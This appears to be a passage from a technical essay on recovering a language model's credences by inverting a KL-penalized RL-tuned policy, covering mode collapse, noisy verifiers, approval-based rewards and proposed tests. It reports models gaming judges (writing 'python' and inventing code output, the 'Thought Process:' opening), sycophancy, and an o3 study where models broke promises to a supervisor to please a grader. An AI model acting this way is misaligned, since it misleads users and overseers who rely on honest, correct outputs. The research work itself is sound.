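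N(a) is the number of times a appears in the group, Adv(a) is the advantage of a, and Z′ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The exponential equals 1 for an answer that doesn't appear, so its probability changes only through Z′. If Z′ is greater than 1, the answer becomes less probable, even if it is right.

Suppose answers A and B are always right and C is always wrong, with reference probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A group of four responses contains A three times and C once. After GRPO's normalization, A's advantage is 0.577 and C's is −1.732. With β = 1, Z′ is 1.147 and the best policy for this group is (0.538, 0.349, 0.113). B has lost probability only because it wasn't sampled. Inverting this policy would put A's chance of being correct 0.43 above B's, although both are 1.

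A single gradient step moves the model only part of the way to this policy. If it got all the way there, the chance that the next group of four contained no B would rise from 13% to 18%, so one group without B makes another more likely. The reward never corrects the imbalance, because both answers earn the same. Only the KL penalty pulls the two back towards their original proportions, and its effect is weak when β is small.

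Fan and colleagues observed this in a small classifier. They trained it on pictures of Persian cats, each represented by a fixed list of numbers, and rewarded the labels "Cat" and "Persian" equally. In every setting, it eventually gave only one of the two labels, and which one depended on chance early in training. Larger groups and dividing by the standard deviation slowed this collapse, while momentum and the AdamW optimizer usually made it worse.

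Language models do the same. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. They used KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up giving a single number, usually but not always 1, which the original model preferred. Under the formula, the ratio between the two numbers would have stayed the same, so the formula can't explain why different runs ended on different numbers.

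This is the most direct evidence against naive inversion, because here the true chances are known to be equal. Suppose the reference model gave 1 a probability of 60% and the tuned policy gave it 99.9%, a rise of 6.5 in log-odds. With β = 0.03, the inversion would put the chance that 1 is correct 0.2 above the chance for 2. With β = 0.001, the error would be only 0.007, but a run with such a small β would probably stop too early, and the inversion would then shrink the real differences as well.

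Errors also spread from one question to another, because the model uses the same weights for every question. Fan and colleagues kept training their classifier on Persian cats and tested it on Siamese cats, which it never saw in training. Its accuracy on Siamese cats fell, and it fell faster when their features were more similar to those of the Persians. Sharing weights is harmless if the model can't tell two questions apart, since p(a) is then an average over both. But if the model treats two questions as related and their right answers differ, sharing does damage, because the log-ratios on one question then partly reflect what happened in training on the other.

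Some networks can't represent the best policy at all. Dymetman tested this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched, which made 9 of the 27 sequences correct. The policy chose each token by looking only at the one before it, so by the last position it had no access to the first. Dymetman calculated every gradient exactly, which rules out sampling accidents. The sequences that remained were these:

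| β | Most probable sequences | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 000 at 97%, 020 at 1.7%, 010 at 0.5% | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 000 at 99.3% | 0.06 |

All nine correct sequences have the same chance of being correct, so their log-ratios should be equal. At β = 0.2, if the reference model gave 000 and 222 the same probability, the inversion would give them chances of being correct that differ by 0.3. Dymetman found another policy that the same limited network could represent and that was much closer to the ideal one, with a total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) of about 0.37 instead of 0.67. But that policy produced correct sequences less often, and with a small β the net score mainly rewards accuracy. A large language model is far more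 flexible than this network, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but not how strong it is in practice.

Even a network that can represent the best policy may not reach it. When Dymetman let the last token depend on both earlier ones, exact gradient ascent still collapsed at small β, because the steep early gain in accuracy pulled the policy towards a single sequence. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. This supports lowering β in stages and is another reason to be wary of starting with a small one.

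In other cases, such as when β is small, the best policy is itself concentrated. GX-Chen and colleagues add in their 2026 conference abstract that equal rewards tend to have the same effect, which is true if the reference model already strongly favors one right answer. The optimum loses no information in either case, because its log-ratios are exact. But by their calculation, a difference of 0.1 in reward at β = 0.001 should make one answer more than 10⁴³ times as probable as another with the same reference probability, and no run can accurately set a probability as small as the second answer's.

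GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of right answers that have low probability under the reference model, just enough to make all the right answers equally probable at the optimum. With this change, many runs in the task with the two numbers produced both numbers almost equally often. Recovering credences from such a run would require subtracting the extra reward, because the simple formula would otherwise overestimate the chance that those answers are correct.

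### Testing the ranking

Sharpening and collapse both make a model overconfident, so a high ECE doesn't distinguish them. They can be distinguished by ranking answers by log-ratio, because sharpening preserves this ranking and collapse disturbs it. This test requires labelled questions and access to both models, but not the values of β or the constant β ln Z.

For a question with several candidate answers, one checks how often the right answer has a higher log-ratio than a wrong answer to the same question. Log-ratios can't be compared across questions, because the constant differs between them. For questions with two answers, the constant cancels in the rise in log-odds, so one can compare that rise across questions and calculate an AUROC.

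Suppose there are 300 two-answer questions in three sets of 100. The reference model is calibrated and gives its favored answer 90%, 70% and 55% in the three sets, so that answer is right 90, 70 and 55 times. One run follows the formula with β = 0.1. In another, accidents of sampling have raised the log-odds by about the same amount everywhere:

| | Before training | Sharpened | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
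| Rise in log-odds | none | 8, 4, 1 | 7.0, 7.5, 7.2 |
| Probability of the favored answer | 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.99996, 0.992, 0.769 | 0.9999, 0.9998, 0.9994 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| AUROC of the probability | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| AUROC of the rise in log-odds | none | 0.69 | 0.39 |

ECE gets worse in both runs. The AUROC of the rise in log-odds stays at 0.69 in the sharpened run but falls below 0.5, the level of guessing, in the collapsed run. With 300 questions, an AUROC of this size is typically off by about 0.03, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

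Ranking by the tuned probability would have missed the collapse. The reference model had already put the three sets in the right order, and training preserved that order by adding nearly the same amount to each set's log-odds. Any information about confidence left in the collapsed policy comes from the reference model, and training has added nothing that an inversion could recover. The opposite mistake is also possible, because under a strong penalty the tuned probabilities can rank answers wrongly when the log-ratios rank them correctly.

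The closest thing to this test on real models is Oh and colleagues' work on customer-service tasks, which suggests that a good part of the ranking survived in those public models. However, they compared attempts at whole tasks rather than candidate answers to a question.

Taking log-ratios corrects for different reference probabilities only if the run had a true KL penalty that took effect. Without a penalty, gradient ascent changes an answer's probability more slowly the closer it is to certainty. After training for ηt = 1,000, an answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct that started at 50% has gained 6.0 in log-odds, while an answer with a 0.9 chance that started at 99.9% has gained only 1.0. The test would indicate collapse, even though solving the equation for gradient ascent would recover both chances.

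Using K3 in the loss causes a milder version of the same problem. At β = 0.1 and without GRPO's normalization, an answer with a 0.8 chance of being correct that starts at 50% probability gains 2.5 in log-odds, while one with a 0.9 chance that starts at 99% gains 2.2. Ranking the questions by the quantity that replaces the log-odds difference in the run's formula fixes this. If the formula is unknown, one can still compare questions on which the reference model gave the favored answer about the same probability.

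## Why approval-based rewards break the inversion

The inversion recovers credences only if training rewarded correct answers and nothing else, even when the run follows the formula perfectly, with no collapse and a known β. The formula depends only on each answer's average reward, so for any other reward, that average, r(a), replaces p(a). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this general form to analyze models trained on human preferences. Solving it gives r(a), so if the reward is someone's approval, the inversion gives the chance of approval, however carefully one measures the model's probabilities.

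### The chance of approval

Suppose a judge, who may be a person or a language model, accepts or rejects each answer, and an accepted answer earns a reward of 1. Among the questions where answer a is right, the judge rejects it on a share m(a). Among those where it is wrong, the judge accepts it on a share f(a). The average reward is then

$$r(a) = p(a)\,\bigl(1-m(a)\bigr) + \bigl(1-p(a)\bigr)\,f(a).$$

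Take a user who asks whether their business plan is sound. "Yes" flatters the user and is correct with chance 0.3, while "no" is unwelcome and correct with chance 0.7. The judge is lenient towards the flattering answer and strict with the unwelcome one. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer 50%, training on approval has this result:

| | Flattering | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | 0.3 | 0.7 |
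| Accepted when right | 95% | 80% |
| Accepted when wrong | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of approval | 0.705 | 0.575 |
| Tuned probability | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Chance from the inversion | 0.565 | 0.435 |

The flattering answer's expected approval is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705, and the unwelcome one's is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.575. The inversion correctly recovers the difference of 0.13. But requiring the two credences to sum to 1 then gives the flattering answer 0.565, which is almost twice its true chance of 0.3 and makes it seem more likely than not to be correct. With a reward for correctness, the model would have given that answer with a probability of only 1.8%.

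Using an abstention as an anchor does not reliably expose the error. If the judge never accepts "I don't know", the anchored values are 0.705 and 0.575, which sum to 1.28 instead of 1, but an overestimated β could produce the same sum. If the judge accepts "I don't know" 14% of the time, the anchored values are 0.565 and 0.435, which sum to exactly 1, so the check misses the error.

### Error rates that are the same for every answer

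If m and f don't depend on the answer, the approval equation is a straight line in p(a), and solving it gives

$$p(a) = \frac{r(a) - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

The denominator is Youden's index, J, which is the rate at which the judge accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. When one answer's approval is subtracted from another's, f cancels and only J remains, so constant error rates have the same effect as changing the penalty from β to β/J. Using β/J in the simple inversion corrects for them. Estimating β from labelled questions makes this correction automatically, because the estimate comes out as β/J.

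Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of the automatic checkers and judges used in RLVR, which they call verifiers. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measured the error rates of three reward models after turning their scores into accept-or-reject decisions. The last column of the table shows what the simple inversion would give for an answer with a true chance of 0.9, if these rates applied equally to both answers:

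| Judge | Source | Rejects right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Chance from the inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | – | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | Gupta and Joshi | 10.4% | 0% | 0.86 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | El Mansouri and colleagues | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.74 |
| Language model as verifier, mathematics | Gupta and Joshi | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.70 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, mathematics | El Mansouri and colleagues | 32.4% | 21.6% | 0.68 |
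| RM-Mistral-7B, programming | El Mansouri and colleagues | 23.3% | 53% | 0.59 |

Constant errors pull every chance towards one half but preserve the order as long as J is positive. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that the sign of J also determines whether training improves accuracy. In their theory of GRPO without a KL penalty, a positive J leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect checker, but more slowly, while a negative J drives accuracy to zero. They found the predicted change of direction at J = 0 when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, noise also lowers the final success rate, as expected if the effective penalty is β/J.

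GRPO needs a further correction when the judge errs independently on each response. If both error rates equal f, Davis and Recht's result for large groups leads to this inversion when K3 is in the loss:

$$2p-1 = \frac{\beta\,(\pi-\pi_0)}{\pi(1-\pi)}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{t(1-t)}}{J}, \qquad t = f + J\pi.$$

With p = 0.9, π₀ = 0.5, β = 0.04 and error rates of 10%, training settles at about π = 0.990. The earlier formula, which assumes an error-free checker, would convert that to a probability of 0.60.

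### Error rates that depend on the answer

If the judge's error rates vary by answer, K answers give at most K approval values, but the unknowns are K chances of being correct and 2K error rates. The approvals of 0.705 and 0.575 in the example fit any chance from 0 to 1 that the flattering answer is correct. It could always be wrong, with the judge accepting 70.5% of flattering falsehoods and 57.5% of unwelcome truths. It could also always be right, with the judge accepting 70.5% of flattering truths and 57.5% of unwelcome falsehoods. Measuring the two models' probabilities more precisely would not distinguish between these explanations.

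When exactly one of two answers is right and none of the judge's error rates exceeds e, the probability recovered by the inversion is off by at most e. If every rate is below 2%, the inversion is accurate to within 0.02, even if the errors all favor the same answer. In the example, the largest rate is 60% and the result is off by 0.265. The difference between rewarding correctness and rewarding approval is therefore a matter of degree, and in a given run it depends on how large the judge's errors are and how much they differ between answers.

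Many "verifiable" rewards fall partway along that scale. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically equivalent rewrites. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. Weak unit tests for programs, by contrast, mostly fail by accepting wrong code.

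A judge's error rates can also vary between questions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models as judges without access to the correct answer. The judges recognized right answers less often on harder problems and spotted errors less often when stronger models made them. Gupta and Joshi report from this work that judges rejected 49.0% of right responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. If the judge accepted 20% of wrong answers on both, the inversion would turn a chance of 0.9 into 0.62 on the hard problems and 0.82 on the easy ones. The answers to each question would still be in the right order, but differences in confidence between questions would partly reflect how hard the questions are to judge.

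### How training moves towards the judge's errors

An answer's approval is an average over its wordings, and training changes which wordings the model uses. Suppose an answer is always wrong. The reference model states it plainly 99% of the time, and the judge accepts that wording half the time. The other 1% of the time the model states it with great confidence, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The average approval is 0.504. But the formula favors each wording according to its own approval, so the inversion of the answer's total probability returns

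$$\beta \ln\bigl(0.99\,e^{0.5/\beta} + 0.01\,e^{0.9/\beta}\bigr),$$

which is 0.543 at β = 0.1 and 0.854 at β = 0.01. In the second case the model states the answer confidently almost every time.

The same shift helps when the checker wrongly rejects answers. Suppose an answer is always right, but the checker accepts it only in a format that the reference model uses 1% of the time. The inversion returns 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01, both much closer to the true value of 1 than the initial approval of 0.01. A small β therefore reduces the error from wrong rejections that the model can avoid by rewording, but increases the error from wrong acceptances that it can trigger.

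Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found this asymmetry in training. They had models add decimal numbers and built specific flaws into an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in a common format, the model stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. With a checker that wrongly accepted answers close to the true value, nearly 100% of the model's wrong answers were being accepted by about step 50, and learning stalled.

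In other runs, the checker accepted any response containing a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker, leveled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". With "python", the model had learned to write code and then make up the code's output. Once nearly every response contains the word, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so J is close to 0 and the log-ratios stop gaining information about correctness. Egashira and colleagues also found that training can collapse completely even when the checker's initial error rate is low. An audit of the checker before training can therefore miss the errors that lead to collapse.

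### Scores from pairwise comparisons

In RLHF, the judge is usually a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of such choices, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's.

The predicted choices depend only on differences between scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every comparison probability unchanged. The tuned policy doesn't change either, but an abstention no longer has a known reward of 0. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only between responses connected by similar training comparisons. If raters rarely compared "I don't know" with an actual answer, even the difference between their scores means little.

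The scores aren't probabilities either. Suppose A scores 3 points more than B. With β = 0.1, training raises A's log-odds by 30, and the simple inversion returns a difference of 3 between two chances that can differ by at most 1. One can convert the score difference into a preference rate, which is 95.3% here. If raters always chose the right answer, and the reward model could tell apart the same questions as the policy, that rate would be A's chance of being correct. The inversion would then be

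$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\operatorname{logit}\pi - \operatorname{logit}\pi_0)}}.$$

With real raters, this formula returns how often they prefer A. Suppose raters comparing the two answers about the business plan pick the flattering one 95% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The formula then gives the flattering answer 0.705, which is further from the truth than before.

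The comparisons may not reveal the problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a habitual preference for familiar formats or concise answers can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and still reverse the ranking raters would give after careful thought. Without further assumptions, the same choices are also compatible with a range of combinations of real preference, inattention and habit, so a reward model that predicts people's choices well may have learned any of these.

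### Rewards for format, length and style

Many runs, like the final stage of *DeepSeek-V3.2*, pay for other things besides correctness. If correctness has weight w and the other terms average s(a), the expected reward is

$$r(a) = w\,p(a) + s(a).$$

Reward terms that are the same for every answer cancel, but others distort the result in proportion to how much they differ between answers. If a run with w = 1 adds a bonus of 0.1 for the required format, and A always gets it while B gets it half the time, A's chance comes out 0.025 too high. A penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens causes a larger error if A typically takes 3,000 tokens and B takes 1,000, making A's chance 0.1 too low. Since a program calculates both terms, developers who kept the logs can subtract them, as long as they allow for the change in wordings during training.

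Style and completeness are harder to subtract because they need a judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) studies rewards in which a language model checks a response against a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. Suppose correctness and completeness each have half the weight. Answer A has a 0.6 chance of being correct and a 0.5 chance of being judged complete, while answer B has chances of 0.4 and 0.9. Their expected rewards are 0.55 and 0.65, so the inversion gives A a credence of 0.45 and ranks B first. Subtracting the completeness term and doubling the remainder restores 0.6 and 0.4, but any error in the measured completeness carries over to the recovered chances.

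A reward designed to prevent flattery can leave no change in the model's probabilities to invert. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief that stops training from making agreement more common. If developers applied this penalty to every flattering answer in the business-plan example, it would be 0.13, equal to the difference in approval. The tuned policy would keep the reference model's probabilities, so the simple inversion would give both answers 0.5. Adding the 0.13 back would recover only the difference in approval.

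### Evidence from sycophancy and grader-pleasing

In 2022, Perez and colleagues published early evidence of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues describe it as unusual among failures because it often gets worse with training on human preferences. They cite a 2024 study in which Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. In the approval equation, f is therefore higher, or m lower, for answers that agree with the user.

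Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models learn this preference. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it scored higher and less common on the others. Correction scored higher on most prompts, but an outsider can't identify those prompts by inverting a policy trained on these reward models.

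Language models used as judges can be fooled by single symbols or stock openings. Gupta and Joshi report that these raised the average share of wrong responses accepted to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. In one training run with such a judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the training reward with GPT-4o's grades during training on mathematics. The two diverged after about 450 steps when the reward came from a verifier fine-tuned for the task, but stayed close when it came from a rule-based checker.

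Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this kind of exploitation in open-ended questions about medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) and compared the judge's decisions with those of three frontier models. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. But better judging does not fix a reward scheme that rewards the wrong mix of qualities. Even after training with a strong judge, other judges who did not see the criteria preferred the original model's responses, and factual correctness was among the qualities that had declined.

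Models do not learn to exploit every flaw in their reward during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and wordiness as typical exploits of judges that use criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that when the paper's researchers planted eight biases in a judge, models exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that wrong code that passed weak unit tests did not become more common during training. Still, close to half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. An inversion could therefore be accurate on average over such a run but badly wrong on those tasks.

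A model can also learn something more general than a judge's particular weaknesses. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needed that tool to finish.

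The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. In similar tests with harmless choices of coding style, the model also became more likely to follow the grader over users or leadership during the run, while its preferences between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, and Højmark and colleagues can't fully rule out that some feature of the documents favored one side.

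This study didn't measure the probabilities of factual answers, so it isn't a direct test of inversion. It does affect how to interpret the recovered number, even for a run with an accurate checker. On the training questions, a model that predicts which answers are right can have the same probabilities as one that predicts which answers the checker will accept. On new questions where the model expects a different or less reliable grader, the recovered number may be the model's probability that this grader will accept the answer.

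### How far labelled data can repair the inversion

An obvious reply is that developers can measure a judge's errors. They can collect answers whose correctness they know, record what the judge accepts, and put the measured rates into the approval equation. In the business-plan example, this works. With p for the flattering answer's chance, its approval is 0.60 + 0.35p and the unwelcome answer's is 0.80 − 0.75p. Setting the difference to the recovered 0.13 gives

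$$-0.20 + 1.10\,p = 0.13,$$

so p = 0.3. The result tolerates some error in the rates: if the developers measured the acceptance of flattering falsehoods as 55% instead of 60%, they would get 0.33.

Estimating the rates takes a manageable number of labels if one pair applies to all answers. El Mansouri and colleagues used about 750 right and 750 wrong answers to school mathematics problems. With that many labels, typical sampling error would put J off by about 3% for AceMath-7B-RM, which would shift a recovered chance of 0.9 by about 0.01. But they used one pair of rates for all prompts and made the wrong answers by altering numbers in right ones. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a judge may catch such changes more easily than a strong model's own mistakes, so the measured f may be too low. Separate rates for flattering and unwelcome answers, or for easy and hard questions, need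 a similar sample for each category, and researchers must first identify the right categories.

The labelled answers also have to reflect the change in wordings. For each answer, the inversion returns an approval between the judge's average approval of the reference model's wordings and its average approval of the tuned policy's wordings. For the always-wrong answer in the example at β = 0.1, these averages are 0.504 and 0.642, and the inversion returns 0.543. Measuring the judge on responses from both models therefore gives a range for the correction. If training has moved the model to wordings that the judge nearly always accepts, the range is wide, and J may be so close to 0 that dividing by it magnifies every other error.

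Labels have to come from something more reliable than the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their three frontier models as a stronger reference but not as the truth, since these models agree with human graders only about as well as the graders agree with one another. On questions that nobody can check, f is unknown, and error rates from checkable questions may not apply. Where plenty of labels exist for each kind of answer, developers can count how often that kind is right and don't need the inversion. The correction is most useful when there are enough labels to measure a few stable error rates but too few to measure the accuracy of each kind of answer.

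## Testing whether the recovered numbers are credences

The inversion can produce a number that looks like a probability but reflects a judge's approval or a run that stopped too early. Six tests help distinguish such numbers from credences. The early tests are easy to run and catch crude mistakes, while the later ones check for something closer to what people usually mean by belief.

### From valid probabilities to bets

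The recovered values should lie between 0 and 1, and the different ways of fixing the constant β ln Z, such as normalization and the abstention anchor, should agree. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the constant another way, by sampling responses from the reference model, averaging e^(reward/β) over them, taking the logarithm and multiplying by β.

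That estimate assumes that the policy can distinguish the question from others. For the ten questions from earlier that the model can't tell apart, with β = 0.1, the estimate is 0.931 where A is right, 0.880 where B is right and 0.839 where C is right. The true constant is 0.534, which comes from averaging each answer's rewards over the ten questions before taking exponentials. So if the anchor gives a constant close to the single-question estimate, the model has probably memorized the answer.

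Passing this test means little, because an assumed β that is too small pulls every value into the valid range. The next test is calibration on questions used neither in training nor in estimating β. Sampling noise gives even perfect credences an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.03 on 1,000 questions split into ten equal bins. To show that the inversion adds something, the recovered values should also have a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than two simpler alternatives, the reference model's own probabilities and the tuned model's probabilities after a single temperature correction.

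Calibration only checks averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. To check each number separately, the experimenter has to set the chances. Suppose stones of an invented kind are red 60% of the time and blue otherwise, and a model has to guess the color of the next one. The recovered number for red should be 0.6.

Credences in a claim and its negation should also sum to 1. The inversion guarantees this for the two answers to a single question, so the test must use separate questions, such as "Is the next stone red?" and "Is it blue?" when every stone is one or the other. Suppose the reference model says yes to each question 70% of the time. With β = 0.25, the best policy says yes to the red question 83.9% of the time and to the blue one 51.2% of the time. These tuned probabilities add up to 1.35, but the inversion returns 0.6 and 0.4. Similarly, the recovered chances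 of "red and heavy" and "red and light" should add up to the chance of red.

New evidence should change the numbers by the right amount. If 80% of red stones and 40% of blue ones are heavy, learning that a stone is heavy should raise the chance of red from 0.6 to 0.75, and learning it is light should lower it to 0.33. Since 64% of all stones are heavy, the weighted average of the two is 0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 0.33 = 0.6, the chance before the weight was known. With a 50/50 reference model and β = 0.25, the tuned probabilities of red are 69.0% without the weight, 88.1% for a heavy stone and 20.9% for a light one. The weighted average of the last two is 63.9% rather than 69.0%, so the tuned probabilities fail this check even after perfect training. The check tests reasoning from evidence only if some combinations of stone and weight are absent from training, because otherwise the model may have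 learned each frequency separately.

The most demanding test is whether the recovered number predicts the model's other choices. Suppose a bet wins r points if the stone is red and loses one point if it is blue. Someone who cares only about the average gain should accept if the chance of red is above 1/(r + 1). If the model's recovered credence in red is 25%, it should accept when r is 4 (a threshold of 20%) and refuse when r is 2 (a threshold of 33%). The bets must not have been part of training, because the model could then have memorized the responses.

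Abstentions are harder to interpret. As *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out, a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else does not explicitly reward abstaining. A model trained this way may answer every question, even when told to abstain below 80% confidence, because a wrong answer scored no worse than an abstention during training. A program could instead discard every answer whose recovered chance of being correct is below the target. That would test whether the number is useful, but not how the model uses its own information, because the program would be making the decision.

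### An experiment with known probabilities

A small language model and 40 invented kinds of stone would be enough to run all six tests. Each kind has its own chance of being red, between 0.05 and 0.95, with several at exactly 0.5. The program draws a new color each time it asks a question, so there is no fixed answer to memorize, and it grades all responses in a group against that color. The model answers "red", "blue" or "unknown" in a single token, without a reasoning trace, so its probabilities can be read directly. The reward is 1 for the correct color and 0 for the wrong color or "unknown".

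Before reinforcement learning, the experimenters fine-tune the model until it says "unknown" 10% of the time and divides the rest between the colors in proportions unrelated to the true chances. They then freeze a copy as the reference model. The unrelated proportions matter because with a 50/50 reference model, the tuned probabilities would already rank the stones correctly. Suppose one kind of stone is red 70% of the time but the reference model favors blue by 80 to 20, while another is red 55% of the time and the reference model favors red by 80 to 20. With β = 0.25, the best policy chooses red over blue 55% of the time for the first kind and 86% for the second, so the inversion has to reverse that order to rank them correctly.

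The algorithm is RLOO, which Bereket and Leskovec found well calibrated. It is run with K1 in the reward and one update per batch of responses. At β = 0.25, every answer has a probability of at least 0.3% at the optimum, so all of them keep appearing in training. If each kind comes up 2,000 times, the share of red stones the model sees will typically be within about 0.01 of the true chance.

The experimenters should fix the criteria for failure in advance and use the stated β without fitting anything. The inversion fails if the recovered chances are off by more than 0.05 on average, which corresponds to an error of 0.4 in the log-odds. It also fails if a line fitted to recovered against true chances has a slope below 0.9 or above 1.1. A second run with β = 0.5 should produce log-ratio differences half as large but the same recovered chances. The inversion also fails if the chances recovered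 in the two runs differ by more than 0.05 on average, even if one run matches the true chances.

The pattern of errors helps to identify the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All chances too close to 0.5, by the same proportion | The run stopped early, or the penalty was stronger than stated |
| Errors that depend on the reference probabilities | The penalty did not take full effect |
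| Different errors under different random seeds | Accidents of sampling |
| Errors shared by kinds with similar names | Training on one kind of stone affected another |

Running the experiment first with a table of adjustable scores instead of the language model would separate mistakes in the formula or code from limits of the network. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the policies a network can represent correspond to only some of the possible rewards.

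### The nearest published work

No published study appears to have carried out the whole inversion on a language model trained for correctness and then tested the results as probabilities. The closest work, *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), recovers rewards for approval. It starts from the same exponential formula but uses only sampled responses. It mixes one response from the tuned model with several from the original, and trains a separate network to pick out the tuned model's response. The formula's constant cancels, and the network's scores serve as the recovered reward.

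These scores correlated at 0.89 or higher with the true reward in every configuration. New policies trained on the recovered reward were about as good as the original tuned ones, winning between 48% and 52% of comparisons. This is good evidence that information about the reward can be recovered after training. However, correlation ignores scale and any added constant, so scores of (1.2, 0.6, 0.2) would correlate perfectly with chances of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Beigi and colleagues say that their purpose doesn't require the exact training reward, but recovering a credence does.

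Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, recovered rewards from small Pythia models they had trained to avoid toxic language. The recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. In a simpler demonstration with single adjectives, the recovered reward identified 90% of the target class, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40, so it separated good outputs from bad much better than it ranked them. The researchers also used toxicity labels to choose which outputs to compare, so some of the information came from the labels rather than from the change in the model.

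### Could a rational agent hold the stated probabilities?

There is more evidence on probabilities that models state in words. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same patient's details and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then tested whether a nearly rational decision maker who believed the stated probabilities could make those decisions.

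Their first criterion, *sufficiency*, is that the decision should give no further information about whether the patient is ill once the stated probability is known. If, among patients to whom a model gives 30%, the ones it diagnoses are ill more often than the ones it defers on, its decisions use information that its stated probability leaves out.

The second criterion is *monotonicity*. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. With two actions, this means a higher probability should never make the model less likely to give a diagnosis. With three, the test is whether some set of values for the actions makes the whole pattern of choices consistent.

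Yamin and colleagues prove that data meet both criteria if and only if they fit an agent that maximizes expected utility minus a convex penalty on its choice probabilities. The utility can be any function of the action and the patient's true condition. One of their examples of such a penalty is the KL divergence from a default policy, so the ideal policy of KL-penalized correctness training fits this description, with p(a) in the role of the belief.

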